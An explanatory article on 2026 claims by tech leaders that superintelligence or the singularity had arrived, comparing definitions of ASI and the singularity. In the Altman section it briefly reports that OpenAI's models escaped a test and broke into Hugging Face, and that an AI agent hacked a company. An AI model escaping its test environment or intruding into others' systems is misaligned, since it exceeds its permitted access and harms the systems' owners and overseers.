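# Whether superintelligence or the technological singularity has arrived, and how the terms are used in AI forecasting

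## Who says it has arrived, and the terms needed to judge them

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive domains. The term "technological singularity" is looser. Writers have used it for several turning points, including runaway self-improvement by machines, the end of predictability and explosive growth. For decades both terms appeared mostly in forecasts and science fiction. In 2026 several heads of AI companies began using them to describe the present, and other researchers replied that the company heads were wrong.

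On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude, the company's AI model. Other mathematicians had not yet checked it. Liv Boeree, a commentator, joked on X that this nineteenth-century question about the zeros of a function now affected the valuation of a trillion-dollar company. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, replied to her at 11:26 UTC on 22 November (El Cronista, 2026). Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* quotes his reply: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." Hours later Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that AI still cannot drive a car unaided in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon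 Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces his post, which calls this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

Musk named no model and gave no definition. LeCun gave no definition either, though his reply can be read as requiring a superintelligence to do what a teenager can. The two men could have agreed on everything AI did that week and still disagreed about the word. Both also have a stake in the answer. At the beginning of the year, Musk was developing AI through his startup xAI (Fortune, 2026). *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he was also promoting SpaceX's AI plans on the day of his post. LeCun now works at AMI Labs on an alternative to large language models, the text-trained systems behind Claude and its rivals (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, 2026).

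### Five terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The 2026 claims are based on what such models had recently done, even when the speaker did not specify a model.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on whether that means the ability of the median person or of top professionals, so two people who both expect AGI next year may expect very different machines. *Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) goes beyond AGI, and its definitions differ on which humans it must surpass, on which tasks and by how much. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has defined it strictly as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes his definition alongside the more usual "virtually all cognitive disciplines". An AI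 that surpassed humans at nearly everything except driving could meet the second definition but not the first.

In *recursive self-improvement*, an AI improves its successor, which then does the same faster or better. Engineers using AI to write code for the next model is only part of this. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defined the full version as the point where AI can repeatedly help build stronger successors "with minimal human guidance", and judged in August that the industry had not reached it.

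The *singularity* comes last in the usual account. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes AGI arriving first, then becoming ASI through recursive self-improvement. In this account, people lose the ability to predict or control what technology does next at some point in the process. Several of the people who announced the singularity in 2026 did not follow this order, which is one reason their statements are hard to test.

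### The claims in order of date

In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist by about the end of 2025 (PYMNTS, *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate*). LeCun replied that it was "certainly not next year" (Hindustan Times, *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*). In another early post, Musk placed humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity", a reference to the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing returns (Washington Examiner, *Elon Musk’s big warning on the AI ‘singularity’*). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year" and would be by 2027 at the latest (The Star, *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here*, 2026).

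In late January Musk said the singularity had begun, in an exchange prompted by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. On 30 January Bill Lee, a board member of the company BitGo, wrote "We're in the singularity", and Musk replied "Yeah." The next day Musk qualified this to "Just the very early stages of the singularity", and added that people were using much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. Fortune quotes both posts. The remark about the Sun is the closest Musk came in January to giving a measure of the singularity, and it measures energy. He therefore believed in January that the singularity had started, even though he thought AI smarter than any human was still perhaps a year away.

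Demis Hassabis was more cautious. At the time, he ran Google DeepMind, which develops the frontier models that Google sells. Closing his keynote at Google I/O in May, he described humanity as "standing in the foothills of the singularity". According to The Decoder, he thought AGI possible within the next five years and expected it to bring "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". On his account, the approach to the singularity had perhaps begun, but AGI, let alone ASI, was still to come.

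Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in July when he said on *Relentless*, a podcast about founders, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Reports differ on the date. The Jerusalem Post wrote that he spoke on a Friday, which would make it 24 July. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) says the episode came out on the Saturday, and *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026), the podcast host's own listing, dates it 25 July, which was a Saturday. The 25th is the better-supported publication date. The recording must have been earlier, but nobody seems to have said when it took place.

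Altman gave no definition either, and news outlets defined the term differently. ABC News described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself and progress may become hard to control. The Jerusalem Post described it as the moment when AI gets better than people at generating results. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* defined it as AI both overtaking human intelligence and improving at a rate that people struggle to predict or control. These are different events, since AI could start to improve itself while still worse than people at most things, or the reverse.

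Altman told the podcast that AI had moved along an exponential curve and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. He had already written in his June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) explained that takeoff is the field's word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself, though Altman made clear that he did not yet mean a wholly automated process. In the same essay he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so he treated superintelligence as still to come. He had also predicted that AI would pass human intelligence across most fields by 2030. The Indian Express summed up the podcast as announcing an era of superintelligence, but it does not quote him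 saying that.

Two facts affect how much weight the remark deserves. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public later that year, and days earlier it had disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

Musk made a similar claim at about the same time. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted him by 27 July as saying "We are in the Singularity." On 6 August, Axios quoted a longer version from "last week": "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." If these are one post, it dates from 26 or 27 July, just after the podcast. However, The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* puts a Musk announcement a few weeks before Altman's, so there may have been more than one. Musk's reason, that AI is "superhuman at many things", is weak because a calculator is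 superhuman at arithmetic. He has also estimated that AI will pass the combined intelligence of all humans in about five years, according to Ekonomist's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka uyarısı*. In April 2024 he allowed five years for a similar quantity, the world's total of "sentient compute", to exceed all humans.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on the same Sunday in November as Musk, but in a very different mood. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote, in a post quoted by TheWrap. He cited the Riemann proof to argue that intelligence is no longer what models lack. He came closer than the others to defining the term, describing a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", which would satisfy even Zuckerberg's definition. He also doubted that people could keep control of it. After the post caused an uproar, he added, "What I am saying is this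 path is not inevitable." So by "arriving" he meant a forecast of where the industry is heading, and he thinks it could still change course.

Meta, Wang's employer, has a large financial stake in the word "superintelligence". Wang heads its Superintelligence Labs division, and Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI. In January Zuckerberg had told investors to expect a big year for "personal superintelligence". Someone who warns that their own product may escape control is still telling investors that it is powerful.

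Some industry leaders avoid or reject these terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios, even though his company says that Claude already helps to build its successors. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips run most of this work, called talk of the singularity "made up", The Week reported. He has a strong commercial reason to want AI to look impressive, so commercial interest alone does not explain who says the singularity has arrived.

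These statements differ in strength. Only Musk, in his November post, said that superintelligence itself exists. Musk in his January posts and Altman in his essay said that a process had begun, and in July both said that we are inside it. Hassabis says that we are approaching it, and Wang says that something is on its way. A demonstration that no existing system is an ASI would refute Musk's November post but not Wang's warning. The weaker claims are less risky for the speaker and harder to check. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told Live Science that from any point on an exponential curve things look "impossibly steep in front of you and irrelevantly flat behind you". If he is right, feeling that we are at the decisive moment is no evidence that the moment is decisive, because people at every earlier point on the curve would have felt the same.

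### The older quarrel over AGI

The same people had already disagreed publicly about AGI, the lesser milestone. In December 2025 LeCun, who was leaving Meta, dismissed "general intelligence" as an illusion. Hassabis objected, and Musk sided with him, saying "Demis is right", as Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun* reported. They were arguing about whether AGI is a meaningful idea at all, and anyone who thinks it isn't will not be swayed by a report that somebody has built it.

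Those who accept the idea now apply a stricter standard. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that if someone had shown him today's systems seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI. According to The Decoder's summary, he now withholds the name because they do not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. This may be moving the goalposts, or it may equally reflect something learned about the old definition, which people wrote before they had seen a machine that was very good at mathematics but forgot each conversation when it ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in remarks quoted by The Week, compared working with current AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

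Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, set his standard for AGI in advance. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks that an AI should do at least as well as the best human experts before anyone calls it AGI. They include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel prize. Those three are demanding, but readers can check each task on the list. Marcus treats the singularity as a step beyond AGI, and he told Live Science that the idea that AI had passed it was "laughable". That conclusion is fair on his definitions, but Altman, whose own definition allows the singularity to begin before superintelligence exists, need not accept them.

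### Which definition, which evidence, and who decides

"Has it arrived?" therefore bundles together at least three questions, and people often answer one while appearing to answer another.

Marcus, quoted in The Week, complained that of the executives making the claim, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". That is close to true of the statements above, with Wang as a partial exception. The lack of a definition doesn't make the statements false, but a reader has to supply one before testing them and should apply the same one to both sides.

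In November, Musk cited a mathematical proof as evidence, while LeCun cited cars and household robots. In July, people were discussing an AI agent that had hacked a company. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the hack fell short because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, replying to Altman in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), reject the comparison between humans and machines because, in their view, the two are not climbing a single ladder. Each of these observations may be accurate, but whether it counts depends on the definition. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, is not evidence about driving or about who controls a data centre.

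No body has the authority to declare a singularity, and NDTV notes that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold. In the days after Altman's podcast, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave an 11% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. The outcome of that bet depends on what OpenAI says about its own product. Independent judgment is also difficult. Yaniv Romano, an engineer at the Technion in Israel who thinks the singularity may have come, told The Jerusalem Post that models can produce results faster than the best mathematicians can verify them, and that OpenAI and its rivals already employ many of those mathematicians to check the results.

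## What counts as superintelligence

Musk called the superintelligence of November 2026 "unequivocal", but definitions of superintelligence differ so much that a machine could meet one and fall well short of another. Under one definition, a machine is superintelligent once it equals a human expert in nearly every field. Under another, it must do better in about a year than tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years.

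### Good and Bostrom

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the oldest definition that people still cite. In a 1965 article, he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, organism.earth).

Good's definition is very strict. It covers "all" intellectual activities and "any man however clever", so the machine must play chess better than the world champion and write better novels than the best novelist. Good compared the machine only with individuals, though, so it need not outperform a laboratory or a government. He did not say how large a margin "far" requires. He thought machines were better at fast, accurate routine calculation and people were better at imagination, so a machine that became faster without gaining imagination would never meet his definition.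 The definition is stricter than Good needed for his argument about machines that design better machines, which depends on only one intellectual activity, the design of machines.

Nick Bostrom loosened the standard in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as "any intellect" that "greatly exceeds" humans in cognitive performance across "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, and "of interest" excludes skills that nobody cares about, although the definition does not specify whose interest counts. "Humans" is also vague, but the natural reading is the best human minds, which Bostrom compares with superintelligence elsewhere in the book. "Any intellect" could include a biologically enhanced person or a very well organised group as well as a machine.

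Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, only much faster. He noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. A mind that ran ten million times faster than a person's would get through a year of thought in about three seconds, but clock rates alone don't prove that anyone can build one. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across very general domains, far exceeds that of anything that now exists. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and much cleverer, in the way that people are cleverer than chimpanzees, which couldn't follow a proof even if they had more time.

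A machine could have one of these advantages without the others. For example, an ordinary mind running at enormous speed would clear any backlog of routine work, but it might never think of something that everyone else had missed.

### Outperforming everyone

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced "far" and "greatly" with percentiles in their *Levels of AGI* framework, which the company presented in 2023. The framework classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the performance levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" system at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system at the 99th. A Level 5, or "Superhuman", system outperforms all humans.

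A system can reach the highest performance level in a narrow field. The version of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess program Stockfish and the protein-structure model AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI". It reserves "Artificial Superintelligence" for general systems that outperform 100% of humans, and marks that cell "not yet achieved". General systems, on this grid, handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Physical abilities make a system more general, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues do not require them.

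Under the percentile approach, a system only slightly better than the best human at each task reaches Level 5, whereas Good and Bostrom would both have wanted a wide lead. But the system must reach the percentile on every task, so excelling at one cannot make up for mediocrity at another.

It is less clear how many tasks make a system "general". According to *Defining AI Agents*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that Morris and colleagues treat generality as a yes-or-no property, and propose five degrees of it based on the number and variety of tasks that a system masters. The objection matters when applying Level 5 to a system that is superhuman at a hundred tasks but poor at ten. Level 5 is also hard to apply because showing that a system beats 100% of humans requires knowing how well humans do. Chess has ratings and a champion, but nobody ranks the world's negotiators or head teachers. According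 to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the framework, existing tests miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Later writers have also changed the threshold for AGI. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, place AGI at the level of 99% of human experts and ASI above 100% of them, so moving from AGI to ASI means surpassing only the last 1%. Other researchers place AGI at the level of the median person, which makes the gap much larger. Someone who announces that AGI is here and ASI must be close may be using the expert-level definition while the audience has the median-person definition in mind.

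### Beating a whole field of research

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026), from a group at Google DeepMind, uses a much more demanding definition of superintelligence. It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

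They chose collectives because one AI model can work as millions of instances at once, and it is hard to say whether that is one mind or many. Comparing the instances together with the best a large, well-coordinated group of people could do avoids that question. The group may rely on its most brilliant member if that works better than teamwork.

A second difficulty is that human ability depends on tools. People with textbooks and computers can do more than people without them, so a bar set at "human performance" rises as technology improves. In an extreme case described by Genewein and colleagues, humans could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they limit the humans to the technology and cultural artifacts of 2010. They define an ASI as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people who work under that limit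 on a single problem for ten years. It must also do the same work in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

For a group of 20,000, that is 200,000 years of expert labour, which the machine has to surpass in a year or less. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialised field of research or a large corporation. They offer the numbers to illustrate a "clear step change" above AGI. Nobody could run the comparison directly, because no one can assemble those experts or send them back to 2010, so an observer has to estimate what they would have achieved. A problem that a field failed to solve for decades helps somewhat with that estimate, but the field's researchers were also working on other things, usually in competition with each other. The definition also includes the word "reliably", so one spectacular success in one subject would not be enough.

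Genewein and colleagues considered but rejected an alternative they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. First, this may set a much higher bar, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities could keep contributing long after the system had overtaken any unaided group. Second, the word "obsolescence" wrongly suggests that people would have no role. Even if they could add no thinking to a powerful ASI, someone would still have to use it to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

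*Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets a similarly high bar, describing superintelligence as able to perform intellectual feats that "no human or even collection of humans can". Its bare minimum is many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with excellent coordination. This version specifies the systems' quality, number and speed, whereas Genewein and colleagues specify only the result.

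### Lower bars, and Altman's three

Alan Thompson, an AI commentator who keeps a running checklist of superintelligence milestones, gives the least demanding definition. Thompson (2024), in *Alan’s ASI indicators (first 50)*, defines ASI as a machine that performs "at the level of an expert human in practically any field", so it need not surpass anyone. His AGI performs at the level of the median human, which is about where Genewein and colleagues set AGI too, but their threshold for ASI is much higher.

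Thompson's checklist does not fit his own definition well. Its early items include a first major new mathematical proof, which a single expert can produce. Later items include the end of crime, the use of every planet in the solar system and faster-than-light travel. No human expert can do any of these, and Genewein and colleagues list the speed of light among the limits that would bind any ASI. A machine could therefore meet Thompson's definition with most of his list unchecked, so counting the checked items does not show whether a machine meets it.

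Altman has proposed at least three standards. One is faster scientific progress. In an interview with The Free Press, quoted by Windows Central, he said it would feel to him like superintelligence if the world's science advanced three or even ten times faster, year after year. Many modest systems working together could produce that speedup. Another standard, which he gave in September 2025, is AI making "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" (Fortune, 2025). A single result could meet this standard and may prove little, since computers already do calculations that would take a person more than a lifetime.

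Altman's third standard, which compares performance in a job, comes from an interview that Kantrowitz (2025) published on 18 December as *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*. In the fullest transcription, Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*, Altman offers "a candidate definition" of superintelligence, which is met when a system does a better job as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or scientist in charge of a very large laboratory "than any person can even with the assistance of AI". The Deep View's *Altman on OpenAI's IPO, jobs, AGI and GPT-6* prints a shortened version with the same ending, so the wording of that important clause does not depend on a single transcription.

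That clause makes the standard much harder to meet than it sounds. If the president may consult the system that is competing for the job, she can copy its decisions and do equally well. The system then wins only if human involvement makes the results worse, which is a higher standard than the "human obsolescence" that Genewein and colleagues thought too high. If Altman meant that people may use only weaker AI, the standard is lower, but it depends on which AI they have. The comparison would also be hard to score, because people who follow politics closely can't agree on which past presidents did a good job.

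### Five variables

Most of the disagreement comes down to five choices.

| Definition | Which humans | How many domains | What margin | Time and tools | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The best individual at each activity | All | "Far" | Open | Excluded |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans, probably the best minds | Virtually all "of interest" | "Greatly" | Open | Excluded |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Every individual | A wide range, including learning new skills | Any lead | Open | Optional |
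| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Virtually all | A reliable lead, at about ten times the speed | Ten years, with the technology of 2010 | Unclear |
| Thompson, 2024 | One expert in each field | Practically any | None: equality is enough | Open | Unclear |
| Altman, December 2025 | The best possible holder of each job | Three jobs | Any lead | People may use AI | Unclear |

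The time and tools allowed to the humans being compared with AI get the least attention, but they can change whether a system counts as superintelligent. A system that beats a mathematician working alone for a week may lose to her if she has a year or can use last year's AI. If a definition lets people use current tools, each improvement in the AI available to them also raises the standard a system must meet. Of the definitions in the table, only the one by Genewein and colleagues specifies both time and tools. Mossakowski and Grass instead apply a time requirement to the machine, and even their AGI must work autonomously on tasks that take hours, days, weeks or longer.

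Whether LeCun's complaint about driving is relevant depends on how a definition treats physical tasks. Good wrote of intellectual activities and Bostrom of cognitive performance, so a machine that cannot lay bricks could meet either definition. Driving is harder to classify because most of its difficulty lies in seeing and judging, which are cognitive, rather than in turning the wheel. Genewein and colleagues' phrase "all tasks and domains of human activity" seems to include plumbing and surgery. But they define AGI by cognitive tasks and leave progress in robotics outside their subject, so they probably did not mean to make ASI depend on advances in robotics. By contrast, Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, includes physical embodiment among ten measures of capability and describes a superintelligence as better than humans at any task.

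### Three test cases

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is too narrow to meet any of these definitions, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly rule it out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite it as the framework's example of a "Virtuoso Narrow AI", which places it one level below the top even within Go. Musk's remark in July that AI is "superhuman at many things" describes a system with many AlphaGo-like strengths, and whether that is enough depends on how many domains the definition covers. A bundle of thousands of programs like AlphaGo, one for each field of knowledge, might meet Bostrom's definition. It would still fall short of Level 5, because its parts could not learn a skill that no one had built into them.

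A million software copies of an average office worker would be far from ultraintelligent in Good's sense, since a million average chess players are unlikely to defeat the world champion by conferring. They would not obviously be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense either. Some companies already employ more than a million people, and nobody thinks they far outstrip every existing system. The copies would meet the bar set by Genewein and colleagues on some tasks but probably not others. In a single year they would supply a million years of labour, five times as much as 20,000 experts supply in ten. They would outperform the experts at transcribing an archive, which divides easily into pieces, but would probably do worse at designing a reactor, which needs knowledge that none of the copies has. Genewein and colleagues write that running more instances of a model does not raise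 the intelligence of any one of them, though a large organisation of such workers might be collectively much more capable. Whether the copies count as a superintelligence would depend on how well they coordinate.

The last case is a system that matches a good human expert in every field and exceeds the experts in none. Thompson would count it as a superintelligence, but Good would not have. Morris and colleagues would class it as an Expert or a Virtuoso, depending on how good the experts are. It also falls short of Bostrom's definition if each domain is judged separately, although it would know more than any person, because no one is at once an oncologist, a tax lawyer and a structural engineer. Genewein and colleagues concede that it would "arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence", somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

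The gap between this system and their full ASI may be smaller than it looks. They point out that people can copy software without loss, run it faster on better hardware and let the copies share what they learn. If 20,000 copies of the expert-level system each ran at ten times human speed, in one year they would do as much expert work as 20,000 people do in ten. They would also have newer tools than those of 2010. Doing the same amount of work wouldn't guarantee that the copies outperform the people, though, and copies of one system may all have the same blind spot, which a group of different people would not. Some tasks also depend on experiments that nobody can hurry. But for many kinds of intellectual work, the distance between the lowest definition in the table and the highest may consist largely of hardware and good coordination. If so, the choice of definition could matter for a much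 shorter time than the definitions suggest.

### Is there a ladder at all?

Every definition so far assumes that people and machines can be ranked by intelligence. Riemer and Peter, who rejected Altman's claim in July, say that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". They argue that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs. People learn continuously by acting in the world, and their goals come from having to eat, sleep and belong. A model has no body, needs or stake in anything. It will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract or writing code, but it is hopeless at some things any child can do.

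This objection combines two arguments. The first is that humans and machines work in different ways, which is true but does not prevent us from comparing what they produce. A haulier can find out whether a horse or a lorry delivers more, even though the two work differently. Riemer and Peter make such comparisons themselves when they say who is better at contracts. The second argument is that humans do better in some comparisons and machines in others, so no overall ranking follows. This argument is more serious because the definitions of ASI are about overall superiority.

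One reply is that an average over tasks can rank two things that share no common ability. The decathlon does this. A good javelin thrower and a good hurdler need no single ladder of athletic ability, since officials convert each result into points and add them up. Genewein and colleagues have a formal average of this type behind their definitions. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, devised it, and both men are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*. The formula is:

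$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent π is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes, such as a person, an animal or a program. Each environment μ is a world together with a task, and it responds to every action with a new observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is finite. V is the total reward that π is expected to collect in μ. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

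The remaining term, 2 to the power of minus K(μ), is the weight. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. Simple tasks therefore count for much more than complicated ones, though every computable task counts for something. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible weighted average, though other agents can do better in some environments. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper end of a continuum on which AGI and ASI are regions with no sharp borders.

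Nobody can compute a real system's Legg-Hutter score. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that no program can compute K for every environment, because that would require solving the halting problem, which is provably impossible. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use it literally. The measure does show, as their paper intends, that "more intelligent in general" can have a precise meaning for agents of any kind, regardless of their bodies or needs.

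### Who sets the weights?

The Legg-Hutter score depends to an extreme degree on how results from different tasks are weighted. A decathlon has a milder form of the same weakness. Its officials have agreed on the points tables, but different tables could give the gold medal to someone else for the same performances.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs it. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports that a suitable choice of machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment. For example, a machine could read the single digit 0 as a complete program for Go against a fixed computer opponent, and require every other program to begin with a particular string of twenty digits, the first of them a 1. Go would then have a weight of one half, and all other environments together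 would have less than a millionth. On that machine, AlphaGo would score as more intelligent than any human who plays Go less well, regardless of what else either can do.

Legg and Hutter respond that switching reference machines changes K by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. That amount is negligible for very complex objects, but each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of thirty bits changes the weight by a factor of about a billion. Legg and Hutter suggested choosing the reference machine by a neutral rule, such as taking the one with the fewest internal states. This would prevent cheating, but it wouldn't show that intelligence consists of the tasks that are simple for a tiny machine. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

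They also consider limiting the average to tasks "of current and future human interest", which is closer to what people mean by the word. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that humans are not general intelligences at all, and separates generality over human concerns from universality over every task that anyone could practically tackle in our universe. If the average covers all of those tasks, a machine could score highly on puzzles that no person would ever set. Limiting it to human interests avoids this, but people then decide what counts, and Riemer and Peter could fairly say that we built the ladder for ourselves.

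How systems rank depends on how their scores are combined as well as on the weights. Chojecki combines his ten measures with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, to penalise lopsided systems. Suppose one system scores 1 on nine measures and 0.01 on the tenth, while another scores 0.7 on all ten. With equal weights, the first system ranks higher on an ordinary average (0.90 to 0.70) but lower on the geometric mean (0.63 to 0.70).

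So the choice of weights brings the objection back, but only for systems that are ahead at some tasks and behind at others. A machine that is ahead at every task scores higher under any positive weights, because every term in its sum is larger. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) builds a definition on this idea. A "superhuman" AGI must outperform its human counterpart in at least one game and never lose to it in any other, and human experts must judge its play to be no worse than average. This definition needs no weights, but a machine that does worse than the human in even one game doesn't qualify, however large its lead elsewhere.

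Good's "all" has the same advantage and the same drawback. Bostrom's "virtually all" lies between dominance and averaging, and the objection still partly applies to it, because someone has to count domains before deciding that the exceptions are few. Medicine can be counted as one domain or thirty. People will also disagree about whether a machine can be bad at raising a child and keeping a friend and still qualify, depending on whether they see these as two tasks among thousands or as most of what intelligence is for. Riemer and Peter's argument is strong against anyone who calls an uneven system more intelligent than people without naming the tasks. It would weaken as machines learned to do more of the tasks that children can do and machines cannot.

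## What counts as the singularity

Superintelligence describes how a machine compares with people at a given moment, while a singularity is a change over time, and either could happen without the other. Engineers might build a superintelligence that neither they nor the machine could improve, or technology might advance rapidly because millions of mediocre machines were working on it. Writers have disagreed since the 1950s about which change the word "singularity" refers to.

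### How the word acquired its meanings

The idea appeared in an obituary, *John von Neumann*, in which Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Ulam does not record which of them used the phrase, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines. Both men were mathematicians and may have meant the term technically, though one sentence cannot establish this. In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value, rather than simply growing to infinity. If they meant the term in this sense, they were imagining a future that could turn out in any way at all.

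In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that an ultraintelligent machine would also surpass people at designing machines, so it would design better machines, which would design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that does not refute the mechanism he described. He declined to predict how the later machines would work, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

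The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, based his own account on that inability to guess. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Novelists noticed the problem first, he wrote, because their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". He thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge's singularity requires superhuman intelligence. He thought this intelligence could come from AI, but also from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

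Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Four years of that range remained when Musk posted in November 2026. Vinge also said that if no singularity were coming, people would see hardware performance begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolates the exponential growth of computing to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects people to keep up with the machines by merging with them through devices in their brains. He chose 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. That threshold is arbitrary, since a factor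 of a million would have given an earlier year on the same curve.

People soon mixed these ideas, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, complained about the resulting "Singularity paste" in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He separated three schools. The *accelerating change* school, which includes Kurzweil, claims in its strong form that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's *event horizon* school claims that nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear. The *intelligence explosion* school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, claims that each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction, until superintelligence results.

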